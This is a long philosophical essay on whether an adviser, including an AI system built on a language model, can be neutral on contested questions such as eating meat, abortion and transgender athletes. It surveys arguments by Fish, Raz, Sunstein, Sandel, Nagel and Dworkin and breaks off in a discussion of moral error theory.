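# Whether there is a neutral position on ethics, politics and gender, and what this means for AI advice

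## What it would mean to be neutral on a normative question

Being neutral ordinarily means taking no side in a dispute. Since the 1970s, political philosophers have argued over whether a government can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. The same issue now arises for AI systems built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People ask these systems for advice on what is right as well as for facts. They might ask whether it is wrong to eat meat, whether abortion should be legal, or whether a trans woman should compete in women's sport, and the answer may well sound impartial. To judge whether it is, we need to know what neutrality would require and which part of the question the answer addresses.

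### Facts and norms in the three questions

A normative question is about what is good, right or just, or what ought to be done, rather than what is the case. All three questions are normative, but nobody can answer them well without facts.

The facts relevant to eating meat include whether animals have experiences at all. The 2024 *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* affirms strong scientific support for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Scientific American reported that the declaration also calls it "irresponsible to ignore" such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal. This last claim is normative, and a reader could accept everything the declaration says about birds and still hold that human interests outrank a chicken's. Not every scientist accepts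 the factual part either. When 480 researchers had signed the declaration, a critic writing in The Transmitter called it a "broad overstatement".

Abortion also combines empirical and normative questions. Medicine can establish roughly when a fetus could survive outside the womb, and social scientists can study how a ban affects the number of abortions and women's health. Neither can establish what moral standing a fetus has at each stage, or how that standing weighs against a woman's claim over her own body. People who ask "When does life begin?" usually want to know which biological event matters morally, even though the question sounds purely biological. Whether abortion should be legal is a separate normative question, since a person can think abortion is wrong and still oppose a law against it.

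In sport, people move from fact to norm within a single sentence. In March 2026, the IOC announced in *International Olympic Committee announces new Policy on the Protection of the Female* (2026) that it would limit women's events at the Olympics, from Los Angeles 2028 onwards, to athletes it classes as biological females. It will identify them, with rare exceptions, by a one-time test for a gene that starts male development. According to the announcement, a working group had found that male sex gives an advantage in all events that rely on strength, power and endurance. The group concluded that, to ensure fairness and protect safety, eligibility "should therefore be based on biological sex". The "therefore" depends on a further premise, that a women's category is fair only if it excludes athletes with this advantage. Many people accept that premise, but it is a normative claim rather than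 a finding of physiology.

A month earlier, Sofia Mendes Sieczkowska and colleagues had reached a different result in a review of 52 studies covering 6,485 people. BMJ Group's *Despite greater muscle mass of transgender women 1-3 years after hormone therapy* reports that they found more lean mass in trans women on hormone therapy than in cisgender women (women who are not trans), but no observable difference in strength or maximal oxygen uptake. They concluded that current data "do not justify blanket bans". That conclusion also rests on a premise, in this case about who bears the burden of proof while the evidence is weak. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is weak, since its quality varies and it provides no information about elite athletes.

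The physiology is in dispute too. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at physical fitness of transgender and cisgender*, Alun Williams, a professor of sport genomics, argued that only studies that follow people over time can show what effects hormones have. He wrote that the studies in the review do not convincingly show that the male advantage disappears, and that treatment after puberty does not change height or limb length. Williams declared that he had received research funding from the IOC and had published earlier papers with different conclusions. Readers should know this, but it doesn't determine whether his point about study design is correct.

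On 30 June 2026, a majority of the US Supreme Court held that states may keep trans girls and women out of female school teams (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows state laws regulating transgender athletes*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that a lower court should first have had the chance to establish whether trans girls who have not gone through male puberty have any physical advantage. She wrote that, under the ruling, a state can exclude such girls because it believes they have an advantage, "even if the facts show that they do not" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The decision upholds policies in 27 states, according to *What Schools Need to Know About the Supreme Court's Transgender Sports Ruling* (Walsh, 2026). It settles what those states may do but leaves open what they ought to do, so an AI system that responded by citing the judgment would not have answered the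 user's question.

A question is contested when informed people give opposed answers to it. Not all normative questions are contested, since hardly anyone now defends slavery, and some contested questions are empirical, such as how hormones affect strength. People also disagree about who should decide whether a question is contested. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, treats political or industrial issues as controversial when politicians, industry or the media are debating them. Under that test, a few determined politicians can make almost anything controversial. A test based only on specialists' views would have the opposite fault on moral questions, counting too few as contested, and it is unclear who the specialists on those questions are.

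### What neutrality is not

Writers on AI often use "neutral" and "impartial" as synonyms. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as impartiality, meaning not favouring some political viewpoints over others. But the two words are worth distinguishing. A judge who hears both parties under the same rules and then finds for the plaintiff has been impartial, but she has also taken a side. To be neutral in the stricter sense, she would have had to give no verdict.

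Objectivity means following the evidence wherever it leads. An encyclopedist who gives the age of the earth as about 4.5 billion years is objective, but not neutral between geologists and people who think the earth is a few thousand years old. Objectivity and neutrality can also conflict in AI answers. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of his research on how users perceive political slant, Andrew Hall acknowledges that answers users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that factually correct answers may not seem neutral. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray rejects objectivity as a standard because he thinks the concept is not coherent enough to be useful. He argues that accuracy alone is not enough either, since one can deceive people using only true facts. He is right about accuracy,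 but his complaint about coherence seems too strong for plain facts such as the age of the earth.

Balance concerns how an answer or a programme divides its space between views. A radio producer who invites one guest for legal abortion and one against it has a balanced programme. If she invites one geologist and one believer in a young earth and presents them as equally well supported, she has produced a false balance. Broadcasters have long qualified the idea of balance. Ofcom asks for "due" impartiality, where "due" means adequate to the subject and the programme, and states that this does not mean equal time for every view. The BBC's *Section 04 Impartiality*, since replaced, said that due impartiality is often more than balance and does not require "detachment from fundamental democratic principles". Both organisations left much to the editor's judgement.

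A person can be neutral without feeling indifferent. A divorce mediator may care very much which parent the children live with, and may privately think one parent is right, while helping neither against the other.

### Aim, treatment and effect

Even in the strict sense, neutrality can describe the intention behind a policy, the policy itself or its effects. The political theorist Alan Patten draws this distinction in *Liberal Neutrality* with the state in mind, but it also applies to anyone who gives out help or information. Neutrality of aim means not acting in order to favour one view of the good over another. Neutrality of treatment means giving each view the same help or hindrance, whatever the results. Neutrality of effect means leaving each view with the same prospects as before.

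Suppose a public broadcaster covers an election between a governing party polling at 45 per cent and a new party polling at 5 per cent, and gives each ten minutes. The parties get equal time, but the effect on them is unequal. Voters already know the governing party, so its ten minutes change little, while the new party's ten minutes may be the first time most of the country hears of it. To leave both parties' prospects unchanged, the broadcaster would have to give the new party much less time, perhaps none, which would be unequal treatment.

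Neutrality of aim is a separate matter. Two editors might both give the parties equal time, one because a long-standing rule requires it and the other because he hopes the newcomer will bring the government down. Viewers see the same twenty minutes either way, but only the first editor is neutral in aim. A third editor who allots time by share of support, with no wish to help any party, is also neutral in aim, even though he gives the parties unequal time.

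The example also shows that two of the definitions require a choice. Equal treatment needs a unit, because ten minutes each is equal per party but gives the new party nine times as much per supporter. Equal effect needs a baseline, because "before" might mean the day before the broadcast, or the time before years of news coverage made the governing party familiar. Someone has to choose the unit and the baseline, and the parties will not agree on the choice. Patten defends neutrality of treatment as part of a theory of what a liberal state owes its citizens. He objects to neutrality of effect because almost no policy would meet it. He objects to neutrality of intention, which covers aim, because too many policies would meet it, including ones that plainly privilege one group for some innocent-sounding reason.

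From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that many people believe it led many broadcasters to avoid controversial topics altogether. If so, a rule about how broadcasters treated opposing views had the effect of reducing the debate it was meant to make fair.

For an AI system, neutrality of aim concerns the aim of the developer or operator. Neutrality of treatment might mean giving equally good help with an essay for abortion rights and an essay against them. Neutrality of effect would mean that users' opinions don't change during the conversation, which is an odd thing to want, because a person who learns a relevant fact may sensibly change her mind. In *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, Stray argues that a machine built to have no persuasive effect would end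 up lying to stop people from changing their minds.

Stray's own proposal instead measures how people receive the answer. By his standard of maximum equal approval, the neutral answer is the one that the same percentage of people on each side would call fair to their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since tested the approach in a large-scale human evaluation, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. An answer could do well by this standard and still change people's opinions, or come from a developer who had hoped to change them.

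### What moral claims are

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, rather than which acts are right. Realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so if one person says eating meat is wrong and another denies it, one of them is mistaken. Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only by the standards of some culture or person, so both people may be right by their own standards. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe a kind of fact that does not exist, so neither person has said anything true about right and wrong. Which of these positions is correct affects whether an adviser can be right about a moral question at all, but it does not settle what the adviser should say. A realist, for example, may be convinced that there is a right answer but have little idea which moral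 theory would give it, which philosophers call moral uncertainty.

### How a language model comes to have a default answer

Whatever moral claims are, a system asked the question about meat will give some reply, even if that reply is a refusal. Its default answer is the one it gives when nobody has told it which view to take.

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The model learns facts and grammar this way, and also the opinions in the collection, in roughly the proportions in which people wrote them down. At this stage it has no settled answer on whether it is wrong to eat meat. Given the opening of an animal-rights leaflet or a butcher's advertisement, it will tend to continue in the same vein.

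Later training narrows the range. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. The result reflects both the raters' tastes and the developer's written guidance to them. Some developers also write a list of principles and have a model judge its own drafts against it. The operator, the company that puts the model into a product, can then add standing instructions that the user normally never sees. Fisher and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of such instructions to steer its models away from subjective political questions. A user may therefore mistake an instruction the operator recently added for the model's own default.

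A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so even one that leans neither way on average can lean in a particular reply. Fisher and colleagues count all this among their reasons for thinking neutrality is technically unachievable. They note that bias in training data is often unintentional, though some people introduce it on purpose. Many of the choices that shape a model's default answers were therefore made by people. This does not show that every default favours a side, because that depends on what one counts as favouring.

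### Four views

There are four main views on whether an adviser can or should be neutral on a normative question. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that every standpoint takes a side, so an adviser who claims to be neutral is only hiding a commitment. Defenders of a limited neutrality, including John Rawls and Patten, accept that neutrality itself rests on values, but think an institution can still avoid favouring one conception of the good (a person's or group's view of what makes a life worth living) over another. A third group wants advisers to give the answer best supported by reasons and to admit doubt where there is doubt. A fourth would prefer advisers to state their viewpoints, with enough different advisers for people to compare. The four groups disagree about whether anyone can stand outside ethics or withhold judgement on it, how widely and deeply people disagree, and whether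 anyone can word a question about gender without implying an answer. They also disagree about whether anyone can test an AI answer for neutrality, how each way of answering affects the person who asked, and how much developers and governments should require of AI systems.

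## The case that every standpoint takes a side

People who deny that anyone can be neutral often say that "nothing is neutral". *Defending Neutrality*, published in Liberal Currents, takes this slogan as the charge that the ideal of neutrality contradicts itself, and separates it from the charge that the ideal makes sense but no state could live up to it. Critics have pressed both charges. Most of them had in mind states and courts, which can force people to do things. An adviser cannot, so we also need to ask how much of what these critics say applies to advisers.

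### The reasons for being neutral

Suppose a teacher tells her class that she will stay neutral on abortion, and a pupil asks why. She might answer that people should tolerate each other's views, or that pupils should make up their own minds. Both answers appeal to values that the pupil's parents may reject. If they believe that abortion is killing, they may prefer a teacher who says so to one who lets their daughter decide what to think.

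The American literary scholar Stanley Fish has long made this argument against liberals who ask religious citizens to keep their faith out of politics. He says liberals try to base public life on agreements that nobody disputes, such as that two plus two equals four or that red means stop, but somebody has to decide which beliefs qualify. In *Stanley Fish replies to Richard John Neuhaus*, his side of a 1996 exchange with a Catholic priest, he wrote that what counts as ideological "is itself a determination of ideology". He observed that in the America of the time, autonomy, individual freedom, rational deliberation and civility "go without saying", while Christians were expected to keep their commitments to obedience, faith and respect for tradition private. He also pointed out that the beliefs people treat as undisputed change over time, as when people began to object to the once-accepted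 convention of writing "he" for a person of either sex.

Fish illustrates the difficulty with a court case. The University of Virginia had refused to fund an evangelistic student newspaper, under a rule against paying for any activity that mainly promotes a belief about a deity or an ultimate reality. The rule treated all religions equally but treated religious and secular students unequally. In 1995 the US Supreme Court ruled against the university, on the ground that the rule was biased against the religious viewpoint as such.

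The legal philosopher Joseph Raz denied that a state could even come close to neutrality. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes his definition, under which a person is neutral on principle only if she helps or hinders both sides equally because she believes there are reasons to do so. Those reasons have to rest on some set of values. Iwasa also quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry: "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification."

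The best reply is to agree that neutrality rests on values some people reject. Charles Larmore, for example, looks for principles that people can justify without relying on disputed ideas of the good life, and he doesn't need to be neutral about everything to do so. Similarly, a referee who is neutral because she values fair play disagrees with anyone who thinks teams should be free to bribe referees, but she can still be neutral between two teams if neither of them thinks so.

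Fish would answer that opponents on religion and morals never share that much. In a column quoted by Stanford CIS (2006), he wrote that a firm religious believer does not want dialogue about his beliefs and wants them to prevail. Some believers contradict this. In First Things' *June/July Letters* (1996), a religious reader objected to Fish's claim that people of faith cannot consistently support equal rights and freedom of conscience. In the London Review of Books' *The Trouble with Principle*, a review of Fish's book of that name, Terry Eagleton complained that Fish holds all beliefs to be local yet treats this doctrine as universally valid. Fish is right that nobody arrives at neutrality without relying on values, but he has not shown that a person who relies on them must favour one of two disputants who both accept them.

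### No point in the middle

Iwasa's own argument is arithmetical. He imagines one measurable good that people want in different amounts. If one person wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can be neutral by providing 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third person wants 1, the mean of the three wishes is still 1, but providing that amount now gives the third person everything he asked for while the other two remain 5 away.

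Iwasa concludes that with many people the chance of a neutral value is "almost zero". On a single scale, it is exactly zero when three people want three different amounts. Only the midpoint is equally far from what the first two want, and a third person is the same distance from it only if they want the same amount as one of the first two. Iwasa adds that the state could come closer to neutrality by supplying 1,000, which is almost equally far from what everybody wants, though nobody wants that much.

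The same thing happens with ordinary policy. If three parties want an income tax of 10, 20 and 60 per cent, settling on the middle could mean at least three different rates, including the median (20 per cent), the mean (30 per cent) and the midpoint between the highest and lowest (35 per cent).

| Compromise | Rate (%) | Distance from the parties wanting 10, 20 and 60 | Total distance | Largest distance |
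|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 10, 0, 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Mean | 30 | 20, 10, 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 35 | 25, 15, 25 | 65 | 25 |

The median minimises the total distance but gives the 20 per cent party its whole programme. The midpoint of the extremes leaves the worst-off party as well off as possible. The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances, so it gives one large disappointment more weight than several small ones. Anyone who picks among these has taken a view about whose disappointment matters, and the result is a policy like any other. Under a flat tax, a person who earns 40,000 pays 6,000 more a year at 35 per cent than at 20.

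A party can also pull the mean and the midpoint towards its position by exaggerating its demand. If the high-tax party raises its demand from 60 to 90 per cent, the mean rises to 40 and the midpoint to 50, while the median doesn't change. All three calculations also give each party equal weight, however many voters support it. If most voters support the 10 per cent party, the median voter wants 10 per cent.

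This is a sound argument against confusing the moderate answer with the neutral one, an easy mistake for an adviser to make, but it is much weaker as an argument about neutrality in general. Iwasa judges neutrality by effects, requiring the outcome to be equally far from what each person wants. A librarian who explains all three tax proposals with the same care treats the parties equally without recommending any rate, so she doesn't need to find a middle one, though she still leaves out anyone who wants no income tax. Many disputes also don't lie on a scale. Someone who thinks abortion is killing will not regard a twenty-week limit as halfway to what she wants. Iwasa accepts that his kind of neutrality presupposes measurement and infers that where nobody can measure, nobody can know what is neutral, but one could equally infer that equal distance is the wrong test.

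### Doing nothing

An adviser might try to avoid taking sides by making no recommendations. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has attacked the legal version of this idea, which he calls status quo neutrality. His main example is *Lochner v. New York*. Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* (2009) recounts that an 1895 New York law barred bakery employees from working more than ten hours a day or sixty a week. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down the limit five to four, ruling that it violated the liberty of employer and employee to make their own contract.

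In *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein argues that the state was already involved in the bargain between bakers and their employers, so the court was not keeping it out. Without the law of property and contract, there would be no market in which a baker could sell his labour, and this law was partly why some people owned bakeries and others needed work in them. When a legislature declines to change the results, it keeps one set of legal rules in preference to another. Sunstein thinks the court went wrong by treating the existing distribution of wealth and opportunity as a natural baseline, which made laws that left it alone look neutral and laws that altered it look partisan.

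Iwasa retells an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children quarrel and each appeals to their father. The father knows that if he refuses to intervene, the older and stronger child will win. By refusing, he helps neither child, but the younger one will find this a very odd form of neutrality.

Raz saw that the argument can also be reversed. Uruguay had no commercial relations with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have sold both countries a useful commodity that only one lacked. If withholding the commodity hinders the country that lacks it, Uruguay must start supplying that country to be neutral. But most people would say that a country breaks its neutrality if it starts supplying one side with militarily useful goods during a war. Raz concluded that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline we judge it against, and that we have no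 rational reason to prefer one baseline to another.

The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski thought that we do have such a ground, because both countries went to war with rational expectations about who would supply them, and Uruguay hinders nobody by behaving as they expected. Iwasa objects that rational people can form different expectations in the same circumstances. That is true but hardly matters here, since neither army was counting on Uruguay's help. A worse weakness in Sadurski's reply is that expectations may come from the arrangement people are arguing about. A New York baker in 1905 expected to work long hours, but his expectation does not make those hours neutral between him and his employer.

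Sunstein's argument therefore shows that doing nothing is not automatically neutral. He does not conclude that all baselines are equally partisan. He wants public deliberation to choose a better one, and he regards impartiality as something governments owe their citizens. An adviser differs slightly from a legislature because she doesn't enforce the rules she declines to criticise. If a worker asks whether to join a union and the adviser says only that it is a personal decision, the adviser has not cut the worker's pay. But the worker goes back to the same job on the same terms, and if her employer has already told her what he thinks of unions, she has heard only his view.

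### Setting the question aside

Another way to avoid taking sides is to leave the moral question unanswered and settle only the practical one. Many liberals defend abortion rights this way, saying that the state should take no view on what a fetus is and should let each woman decide. The political philosopher Michael Sandel thinks they have already answered the question they claim to leave open. In his review of John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) asks what would follow if the Catholic Church were right that human life, in the morally relevant sense, begins at conception. Defenders of abortion rights would then have to explain why toleration and women's equality should prevail even at the cost of about 1.5 million deaths a year. Setting the question aside seems reasonable only to someone who is fairly confident that the Church is wrong. Sandel supports abortion rights, but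 he thinks their defenders should argue openly that an early abortion differs morally from killing a child, which he believes they can show.

He draws a parallel with the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas held that Americans were bound to disagree about slavery, so the federal government should pass no judgement on it and let the people of each territory decide for themselves. Otherwise, he warned, there might be civil war. He professed not to care whether slavery was "voted up or voted down". Lincoln replied that a person can say this only about something he does not think wrong, and that no one who thinks slavery wrong can consistently say that people may have it if they vote for it.

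Rawls could respond that equal citizenship is now a settled part of American political culture, so a liberal can condemn slavery while staying out of deeper moral disputes. Sandel grants this for the present day but questions whether the same was true in 1858. The Constitution then counted three-fifths of a state's slaves towards its seats in Congress and required the return of fugitive slaves, and the Supreme Court had recently held that African Americans were not citizens. Someone relying only on the shared political ideas of the time would have had trouble explaining why Lincoln was right and Douglas wrong.

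Thomas Nagel, a philosopher who defends Rawls, gave the strongest answer. In a 2006 review in The New York Review of Books, he separated first-order principles, such as beliefs about abortion, from second-order principles about which beliefs may justify the use of state power. A person can believe that abortion is gravely wrong and also that the state should not impose a religious conviction on people who do not share it. Replying to a letter from Sandel later that year, Nagel asked whether a devout Catholic could oppose a ban on liberal grounds, and observed that some Catholics do. If so, Sandel was wrong to say that defending the right to abortion always implicitly denies that the fetus is a person. One can also defend the right by arguing that a woman may refuse the fetus the use of her body even if it is a person, but that argument takes a side on a different question.

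But Nagel conceded that equal respect for fellow citizens is only one value, and that it may not move someone who is convinced that abortion is as bad as killing a child. With such a person, he said, the liberal argument "would have reached its limit". That leaves Sandel with a weaker claim than he made, but one that is hard to answer. Anyone who sets a moral question aside must at least assume that doing so would not be wrong even if the worst answer to it were true.

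The assumption has less effect when an adviser makes it than when a state does. A teacher who keeps her view of abortion to herself neither permits nor forbids abortion. But an adviser who withholds her view in a grave case still makes the assumption. If a man in 1858 had asked whether to shelter a runaway slave, an adviser who only listed the considerations on each side would have treated the matter as open.

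### Standards of argument

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre denies that the parties to a dispute can agree, from outside every tradition, on how to argue. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), in a passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints, he calls rationality "a concept with a history". He argues that ideas about justice and about what counts as a good reason developed together in particular communities. Quinn, in *Whose Justice?*, describes MacIntyre's book as a tale of three cities: classical Athens, papal Rome in the high Middle Ages, and the Presbyterian Edinburgh of the Scottish Enlightenment. MacIntyre regards liberalism as one more tradition, although many liberals present it as the forum in which people from other traditions meet.

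MacIntyre argues that one tradition can still defeat another in argument. The adherents of a tradition may run into a problem that they cannot solve by their own standards. Some of them learn a rival tradition well enough to describe it as its own adherents would. They may then find that the rival can solve the problem and can also explain why their own tradition was bound to fail at it. This gives them reason, by the standards they started with, to admit defeat. Even Fish, who insists that evidence counts only in light of what a person already believes, allows that a Christian may fail to reconcile the Holocaust with a merciful God and fall into a crisis of faith.

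MacIntyre's account needs no neutral judge, but it does require adherents of rival traditions to care whether their beliefs are consistent and to be able to recognise a failure. This makes his argument convincing against anyone who claims to judge all traditions by standards that belong to none. It applies much less to two neighbours who disagree about a tax, because they accept the same arithmetic and official statistics, and probably most of the same ideas about what makes a tax unfair.

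### Nagel's detached view

Nagel defended a kind of detachment long before his exchange with Sandel. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) argues that a person becomes more objective by stepping back from her present view and forming a new one that includes the old view as part of what she has to explain. She can repeat the step, so objectivity comes in degrees. In ethics, she arrives at a revised set of values, which may keep some of her original reasons and reject others as mere appearances.

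Nagel's main example is pain. Several people are in hospital with severe burns. One says he understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks why the groaning of the man in the next bed should give him any reason to want that man to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy. In his view, the reason is that the other man's pain is just as awful. He calls such a reason agent-neutral, meaning that it applies to anyone, no matter whose pain it is. He finds the alternative very peculiar, because he would have to believe that he has a reason to take aspirin for his headache but that there is no reason for him to have aspirin.

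Fish warned that a believer who sets aside her first premise will find herself "nowhere", and will have to adopt another before she can think at all. Nagel agrees that a view from nowhere would give us no values if we had nothing else to go on. But he argues that we also know how things matter to particular people, including ourselves, and that we have to make sense of that from the detached view. He thinks someone who steps back will find too many values rather than none. Ronald Dworkin later argued that the nihilist's claim that nothing matters is itself a judgment about value.

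Nagel qualifies this by warning that people easily mistake their own tastes for cosmic values. He does not think marathon runners are irrational, but says he could understand their reasons only from within a system of values alien to him. He expects a correct objective view to leave room for such cases. He also denies that the most detached standpoint should automatically override the others. Other writers, such as Donna Haraway, doubt that anyone can have a view from nowhere.

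If Nagel is right, the fact that everyone starts from some standpoint doesn't mean that nobody can correct for it. But his detached view is not strictly neutral. It is impartial between people but takes sides between opinions, because it is incompatible with thinking that other people's pain doesn't matter. On eating meat, it may well also be incompatible with thinking that a chicken's pain doesn't matter. Pain is also his easiest case. He admits that he has trouble arguing that pain is bad because he finds it self-evident, whereas the moral status of a fetus and the purpose of a women's category in sport are not self-evident to anyone.

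### All views, or these two parties

The critics have a strong case that no standpoint is neutral among all views, since any standpoint, however modest, counts against a view that somebody holds. But a standpoint may still be neutral between two particular people on a particular matter. Iwasa's example illustrates both points, because his state had a neutral option until the third person arrived. *The Fluidity of Neutrality* (2009) similarly argues that governments cannot sustain neutrality towards conceptions of the good at the very abstract level some liberals propose, but that they do better to abstain on some questions, the classic one being which religion is true.

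Two Catholics might both believe that a fetus is a person from conception, but one wants the law to ban abortion and the other, like the Catholics Nagel mentions, does not. An adviser can be neutral between them by taking the Church's teaching as given and setting out the arguments about law and conscience. A secular feminist who overheard the conversation would correctly say that the adviser had taken a side. If the feminist joins in, the adviser can no longer take the Church's teaching as given and has to look for other common ground.

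Even two parties may not agree on where the middle is. If only the parties wanting tax rates of 10 and 60 per cent remain, a rate of 35 per cent is equally far from both in percentage points. But the low-tax party can object that 35 is three and a half times its own figure, while 60 is less than twice 35. The adviser cannot find the middle until the parties agree on how to measure it, which they sometimes will.

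A mediator can ask her two clients what they agree on. An AI system that gives millions of strangers the same default answer on abortion is in the position of Iwasa's state after the third person has joined. The system is much closer to the mediator's position when one user describes a quarrel with her brother and explains what they both accept.

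## Whether one can stand outside ethics or withhold judgement

An adviser to strangers who share few beliefs may still hope to stay out of their disputes. On abortion, for example, she could respond in three ways that sound more modest than a verdict. She could say that there is no truth about it, say that she has no opinion, or admit that she doesn't know which moral theory is correct and weigh each theory's answer by how likely the theory is to be true.

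### Denying that there is a moral truth

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), argued that people who deny moral truth are taking a moral position themselves. He called them archimedeans, because they claim to stand outside morality and judge the whole of it from premises that are not moral, such as a theory of what kinds of thing exist. Many of them also claim to be neutral in moral disputes. They agree that slavery is wrong, for example, and deny only that its wrongness is part of reality. Dworkin understood the appeal of this view, which lets someone condemn genocide as fiercely as ever without claiming that people in other cultures are in error.

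Dworkin's main example is an argument about a fetus with a serious abnormality. One person says that abortion is forbidden, another that it is mandatory, and a third that it is permissible but not mandatory. The third person has still taken a position, because she thinks the other two are wrong and that nobody should interfere with the decision on moral grounds. A fourth person says that all three are mistaken because moral judgements cannot be true or false. Dworkin says that the fourth person isn't neutral either. She thinks it is a mistake both to demand and to oppose the abortion on moral grounds, so in his view her position has the same implications for action as the third person's. He repeated the example in a talk, Carnegie Council's *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he called this popular kind of scepticism "unearned".

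Dworkin overlooks a difference between the third person and the fourth. The fourth, who thinks that nothing is right or wrong, has no moral objection to a doctor who performs the abortion, but she also has none to a mob that stops him. The third person would object to the mob. Still, the fourth person has contradicted everyone else, so she needs some other reason for calling herself neutral.

She could say that she has changed the subject. *What neuroscience can (and cannot) contribute to metaethics* describes two people who argue about whether fetuses have rights until one of them says it is all a matter of opinion. They then argue about a different question, whether there are objective moral facts.

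Dworkin doubts that calling a moral judgement objective adds a separate, non-moral claim. He imagines saying that abortion is wrong and then adding that it is objectively, universally and absolutely wrong. He thinks most people would use "objectively" to mean that abortion would be wrong even if nobody thought so, "universally" to mean that it is wrong for everyone, whatever their culture or religion, and "absolutely" to mean that nothing ever outweighs its wrongness, not even a threat to the mother's life. These are all moral claims, so anyone who denies them is making a moral claim too. Dworkin has to invent a claim that is only about metaphysics, namely that the universe contains moral particles ("morons") which act on our nervous systems. Nobody who condemns abortion believes in such particles, so disproving their existence would not affect the condemnation.

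Expressivists try to avoid this argument by holding that a person who calls cruelty wrong is expressing an attitude rather than describing a fact. The expressivist Simon Blackburn also denies that cruelty is wrong because of our attitudes. He regards that claim as itself a moral view, and an offensive one. Dworkin replies that this leaves Blackburn nothing to disagree with, because if the wrongness of cruelty does not depend on attitudes, it cannot be a mistake to call it real. Lang (2010), in *How Far Can You Go With Quietism?*, thinks Dworkin's charge of self-defeat is mistaken, but suggests that a similar charge might work better.

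Dworkin is convincing about ordinary conversation, where "that's just your opinion" is usually a way of telling someone to back off, but less convincing about philosophers. An expressivist can explain what people are doing when they argue about abortion without contradicting any of them, much as a linguist can explain how questions work without answering one. This makes expressivism perhaps the best candidate for a neutral metaethics, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether abortion is wrong.

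Some philosophers think that metaethics has to be neutral. They believe that non-moral claims cannot justify a basic moral theory, but *Metaethics and the Autonomy of Morality* points out that this is hard to reconcile with the apparent moral implications of metaethical theories. One response is to require metaethical theories to have no such implications. But Salinger (2023) points out that a claim can be morally relevant without being a moral claim, such as the claim that chickens feel pain. So an adviser who shows that her theory is not a moral theory has not shown that it leaves every moral view unaffected.

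### If nothing is wrong, is everything permitted?

Error theory is the hardest test for Dworkin's argument because error theorists don't claim to leave ordinary morality alone. They think that nothing has the property of being wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares their view of morality with an atheist's view of religion. John Mackie, the best-known error theorist, accepted that ordinary moral judgements are claims to objective truth, and concluded that they are false. Dworkin therefore did not count him among the neutral archimedeans.

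If Mackie was right, eating meat is not wrong. It seems to follow that eating meat is permissible, but this creates a difficulty for the theory. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, set out the argument using the example of lying, and it runs the same way for meat:

1. It is false that eating meat is impermissible, because nothing has the property of being impermissible.
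2. So eating meat is not impermissible.
3. Every action is either permissible or impermissible.
4. So eating meat is permissible.

But permissibility also looks like a moral property, and error theorists say there are no moral properties. They would have to call the conclusion both true and false.

Streumer and Wodak reject the third step. Some communities used to believe that a house could be spiritually pure or impure. If spiritual pollution does not exist, no house is spiritually impure, but it does not follow that every house is spiritually pure. A stone is not mortal, but nobody would call it immortal. Streumer and Wodak conclude that the third step is a very general moral claim, though it looks like logic. Christine Tiefensee and Gregory Wheeler disputed this use of the purity example. In *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?* (2023), Streumer and Wodak replied that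 principles like the third step are much more contentious than philosophers often assume.

*Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory* (Hamer, 2026) keeps the third step but separates two meanings of "permissible". When we call killing in self-defence permissible, we mean that something justifies an act that would otherwise be wrong, which Hamer calls strong permissibility. When we call pouring a cup of coffee permissible, we mean only that there is no reason against it, which Hamer calls weak permissibility. An error theorist can say that everything is weakly permissible, because in saying so they report only an absence of reasons. Hamer compares weak permissibility to the alleged godlessness of the universe, which is not a supernatural property.

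By the same reasoning, if nothing justifies any action, every action is also "weakly impermissible". An error theorist could tell a diner, without contradicting herself, that eating chicken is both weakly permissible and weakly impermissible. Streumer and Wodak found it arbitrary to treat permissibility as the mere absence of impermissibility, because one could just as well treat impermissibility as the mere absence of permissibility. Hamer can accept both, since in his view neither absence is a moral status.

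Both replies save error theory from contradiction, and both show why "everything is permitted" is a misleading summary of it. A diner who is told she may eat the chicken will probably assume that someone has weighed the bird's interests against hers and decided in her favour, which the error theorist has not done.

But these replies do not make error theorists neutral. Streumer and Wodak admit that Dworkin can still object to the second step on its own. Perl and Schroeder (2017) explain why in *Attributing Error Without Taking a Stand*. "No" is as much an answer as "yes" to the palaeontological question of whether dinosaurs had feathers. Likewise, someone who says that eating meat is not wrong has answered a moral question, and disagrees with vegetarians who think it is wrong.

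Perl and Schroeder suggest a way for an error theorist to be more even-handed. "Jill stopped falling" and "Jill didn't stop falling" both presuppose that Jill was falling, so if she never fell, both speakers have made the same mistake. Suppose that "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is not wrong" likewise both presuppose that there are objective moral standards. If there are no such standards, both speakers are equally mistaken, and the error theorist sides with neither.

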